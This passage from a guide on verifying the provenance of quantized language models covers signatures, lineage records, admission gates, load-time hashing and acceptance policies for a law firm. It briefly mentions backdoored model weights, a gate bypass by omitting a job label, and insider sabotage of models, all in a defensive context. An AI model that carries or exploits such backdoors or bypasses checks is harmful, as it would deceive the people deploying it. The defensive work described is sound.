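Acme can still fix this months later by signing the folder, since the digests haven't changed. It should first compare the public folder with a copy it kept, because the one on the hub may be a substitute. Until Acme signs, the firm can ask a known contact there to read out the root digest, which is slow but doesn't depend on the hub.

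If Acme signed its folder but published no lineage statement, the chain ends at Acme. That may be enough for a firm that wants Acme's legal model and doesn't mind which base it came from. Comparing the model's weights with Granite's could still show whether Granite is a likely parent.

### How records get lost in transit

The firm may receive none of the records it needs, even if the volunteer's repository contains all of them. A program that downloads only the GGUF file leaves the signature and statements behind, as does an employee who copies only that file to a shared drive.

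Issue 587 of the model-transparency project, by ralphbean, compares two ways of storing the records that accumulate around a model. In the first, each record has its own file:

| Who adds the record | Record | File name |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Model signature | model.sig |
| Producer | Build provenance | model.slsa.sigstore.json |
| Producer | Bill of materials | model.spdx.sigstore.json |
| Public hub | Hub's signature | model.huggingface.sig |
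| Company's security team | Team's signature | model.mlsec.sigstore.json |
| Company's security team | Summary of what it verified | model.vsa.sigstore.json |
| Company's registry | Registry's signature | model.corp-registry.sigstore.json |
| Company's quality team | Test results | model.quality.sigstore.json |

The example model has only two files of its own but ends up with eight files of records. In the second layout, which ralphbean recommends, all eight records are lines in one file called model.sigstore.jsonl. Anyone copying the model therefore gets either all the records or none, and having none is easy to notice.

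The file name isn't settled. ralphbean's later code uses claims.jsonl, while the released signing tool still writes model.sig by default. A company that writes its own checking program should make it look for all three names.

The company should archive the producer's records in case IBM later withdraws a Granite release, though the security team may discard its copies after checking them.

Platforms differ in what they carry:

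- **Hugging Face** stores whatever files a publisher uploads, including signatures such as IBM's. When ralphbean wrote the proposal in late 2025, the site did not sign uploads itself. The OMS project hoped to persuade it to.
- **Ollama's library** gives each model a manifest digest, so two people can confirm that they have the same version. Patodiya found no record of a functional test on the library's pages or in the files, and had to infer the quantization recipe from the metadata.
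- **Docker Hub** holds a GGUF file as one layer of a package in OCI format, the standard for container registries. Docker recommends referring to a model by its digest or tag. The digest is safer, because a publisher can usually move a tag to a different file.
- **NVIDIA's NGC catalogue** has signatures for NVIDIA's own models, but a user who runs one in an NVIDIA container has to look for the right one. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user notes the 64-character identifier of the configuration in use, looks it up in a file inside the container to find the catalogue version, and then downloads the signature for that version.

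Docker's tools also let a user pull someone else's model and republish it. Docker's tutorial begins by copying a public model into the reader's account. The new address contains the republisher's name but doesn't identify the volunteer or Acme.

In a registry like Docker Hub, records attached to the model as separate packages can also go missing. Anyone who moves the model to another registry has to copy those packages too, and a plain pull and push may not do that.

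The firm can often recover lost records by hashing the GGUF file and looking for its hash, f3a1, in the volunteer's repository or a transparency log. This fails if a platform has rewritten the file's header or split the file into parts. Whoever changed the file should sign another lineage statement. If nobody has signed one, the firm can compare the file's tensors with those in the volunteer's original, or download the original instead.

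### Gates that admit a model only with its records

People forget manual checks, especially when a deadline is close. A company can instead use a program that blocks any model without the required records.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose such a gate for every point where a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. It works through four steps:

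1. It checks the file format and refuses unsafe ones such as pickle.
2. It verifies Sigstore signatures and in-toto statements if the model has any.
3. It scans the model's packages and files for malicious code.
4. If the company already has tools that watch running software, it can use their reports on risky models.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned checkpoint in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging the model or supplying a signature. If the checkpoint then tries to contact an outside server when opened in an isolated environment, the gate blocks the checkpoint.

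The gate checks for two groups of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Release claims cover the model's digest, its format, any embedded code, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs. Neither group covers quantization, so the law firm would have to require the volunteer's lineage statements as well. The design also records the random seeds and hardware details as hashes, which let the firm confirm values that Acme discloses later, but an auditor repeating the training needs the values themselves.

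Tan and colleagues report no measurements of the gate. They plan to test it on a compromised software package, malicious models collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They would measure delays, false alarms and how often a quarantine notice includes next steps for staff. They define coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that rejected everything would have perfect coverage, so the false alarm rate matters just as much. They also acknowledge that scanning can't reliably find a backdoor in the weights.

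The law firm's gate should distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence. If the volunteer's conversion statement is missing, the firm quarantines the file while somebody asks for the statement or repeats the conversion. If the statement is present but its digest doesn't match, the firm blocks the file, because a legitimate chain shouldn't contain a false digest.

Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes is a simpler check that companies can already use. An administrator records the model's location, its signature file and the expected signer, and labels each job that uses the model. Before a labelled job starts, the add-on runs a small program to verify the signature, and the job doesn't start if verification fails. Sigstore called the first version an alpha, and Red Hat's catalogue now includes version 1.3.1.

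The first version did not check jobs without the label, so a developer could bypass it by leaving the label off. It allowed only one set of rules in each namespace, a subdivision of a Kubernetes cluster. It also verified only the model signature, so it would have admitted the volunteer's file without checking for a link to Acme. A company can work around this last limitation by having its security team check the chain once and sign the accepted file for internal use.

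### Checking the model each time it loads

Kubernetes runs the check before the job starts, and the job may read the model from a shared disk minutes or days later. Anyone who can write to that disk could replace the file in between, so CoSAI recommends checking a model immediately before loading it into memory.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. They worry that companies will skip the check to save time, so they speed it up by hashing on the GPU. Their program cuts the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the digests in pairs until one remains.

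The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. The gain was largest for GPT2-XL with SHA3, where it would reduce 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, the gain was no more than about 52 times on any GPU tested, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The fastest version needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version that first copied the weights into one place doubled the memory requirement.

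Four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical digests. Hashing uses whole-number operations, so it avoids the rounding differences that make quantization and training hard to repeat.

Sentry wouldn't suit the law firm's file as it stands. It hashes the weights of a PyTorch model after loading, so its digest differs from the SHA-256 digest in an OMS signature, and somebody would have to sign Sentry's digest too. It also doesn't hash the chat template or tokenizer. Gan and Ghodsi tested it only on NVIDIA hardware and on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. They assume the machine running the check is secure.

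The firm probably doesn't need a GPU to hash its 4-bit file. The file is about 5 gigabytes, and at the slowest rate Gan and Ghodsi measured, an ordinary processor would hash it in about 15 seconds, which is acceptable for a server that loads the model once a day. A cloud service that starts a new copy every few seconds has a better reason to use something like Sentry.

Checking at every load also protects against insiders. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A check at download would have missed this because the intern was already inside the company.

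### Three acceptance policies

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the model can do if it misbehaves. The working times in the table are rough estimates for one 8-billion-parameter model.

| Stakes | Example at the law firm | Accept the file if | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rewording public newsletters, with no access to other systems | The digest matches one that the volunteer signed or published, the chat template has no unexplained changes, and the file passes a short functional test | Less than an hour |
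| Medium | Summarising clients' documents for a lawyer to review | Accepted signers cover every link, the conversion and quantization rebuild exactly, and the file passes tests for harmful behaviour | About 37 gigabytes of disk space, and a few days of work the first time |
| High | Sending documents to clients or courts without review | The firm has quantized Acme's signed weights itself, an auditor or trusted hardware supports Acme's account of the training, specialists have tested the exact file, and the server verifies it at every load | A second training run or protected hardware, and weeks of testing |

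Under the low-stakes policy, the firm depends on the volunteer. This is reasonable when a person reads every newsletter before it goes out, because a bad model would do little more than waste time.

For the functional test, the firm can copy Patodiya's method. Patodiya chose 15 tasks that 23 working versions of a model had all solved, and looked more closely at any file that solved fewer than 9. The firm should choose legal tasks that Acme's 16-bit model reliably gets right, and be suspicious of any task that every file fails. Patodiya's first scoring counted one task as failed for every model because the task's tests were slow and could time out when several ran at once.

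At medium stakes, Acme's 16-bit folder and the 16-bit GGUF file take up most of the disk space, at 16 gigabytes each. The firm can delete both after the rebuild if it keeps the signed records. It could skip the rebuild by accepting reports from independent rebuilders, if at least two of them have no connection to the volunteer. Such rebuilders are still rare, so most firms will have to do the rebuild themselves.

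The high-stakes policy is hard to meet mainly because of the fine-tune. If Acme can't offer a repeatable training run or a hardware report, the firm can fine-tune IBM's signed model on its own data, or use the medium policy and have a lawyer review the model's output.

### Making the quantized file in-house

The simplest alternative is for the firm to ignore the volunteer's file, verify Acme's signed 16-bit model, and convert and quantize it in-house. The firm then doesn't need the volunteer's signatures, the volunteer's lineage statements, or any rebuilders.

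This takes hardly more work than the medium policy, because a firm that repeats the conversion and quantization to check the volunteer's file has already made its own copy by the time it compares digests. If the digests match, the files are identical. If they don't, the firm has one file whose history it knows and another that it would have to investigate. The one practical advantage of a match is that any test results others have published for f3a1 also apply to the firm's copy.

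The volunteer's importance matrix is the hardest part to do without. The firm can use it, which means trusting the volunteer's choice of text, or compute its own. Patodiya computed matrices from 100 passages of 512 tokens each, about 51,000 tokens in total, so a single computer that can run the 16-bit model is enough. The firm can also avoid the matrix by choosing Q8_0, but the file will be nearly 9 gigabytes instead of 5.

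The firm still needs to test a file it quantizes in-house, because it can't predict from the recipe alone whether the file will work. The plain recipe that ruined Ollama's 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model left the 1.5-billion-parameter version working. Quantizing in-house also doesn't protect the firm if Acme's weights contain a backdoor or turn harmful once quantized.

In-house quantization is the better choice for any firm that has the disk space, uses a handful of models and wants an ordinary format. If Acme publishes only a GGUF file that it has already quantized, the firm can't do this and has to rely on Acme's signature on that file. Someone with a small laptop or a slow connection may be unable to download 16 gigabytes to produce a 5-gigabyte file, and is usually better off with a signed file from a quantizer who has a good record, as long as the stakes are low.
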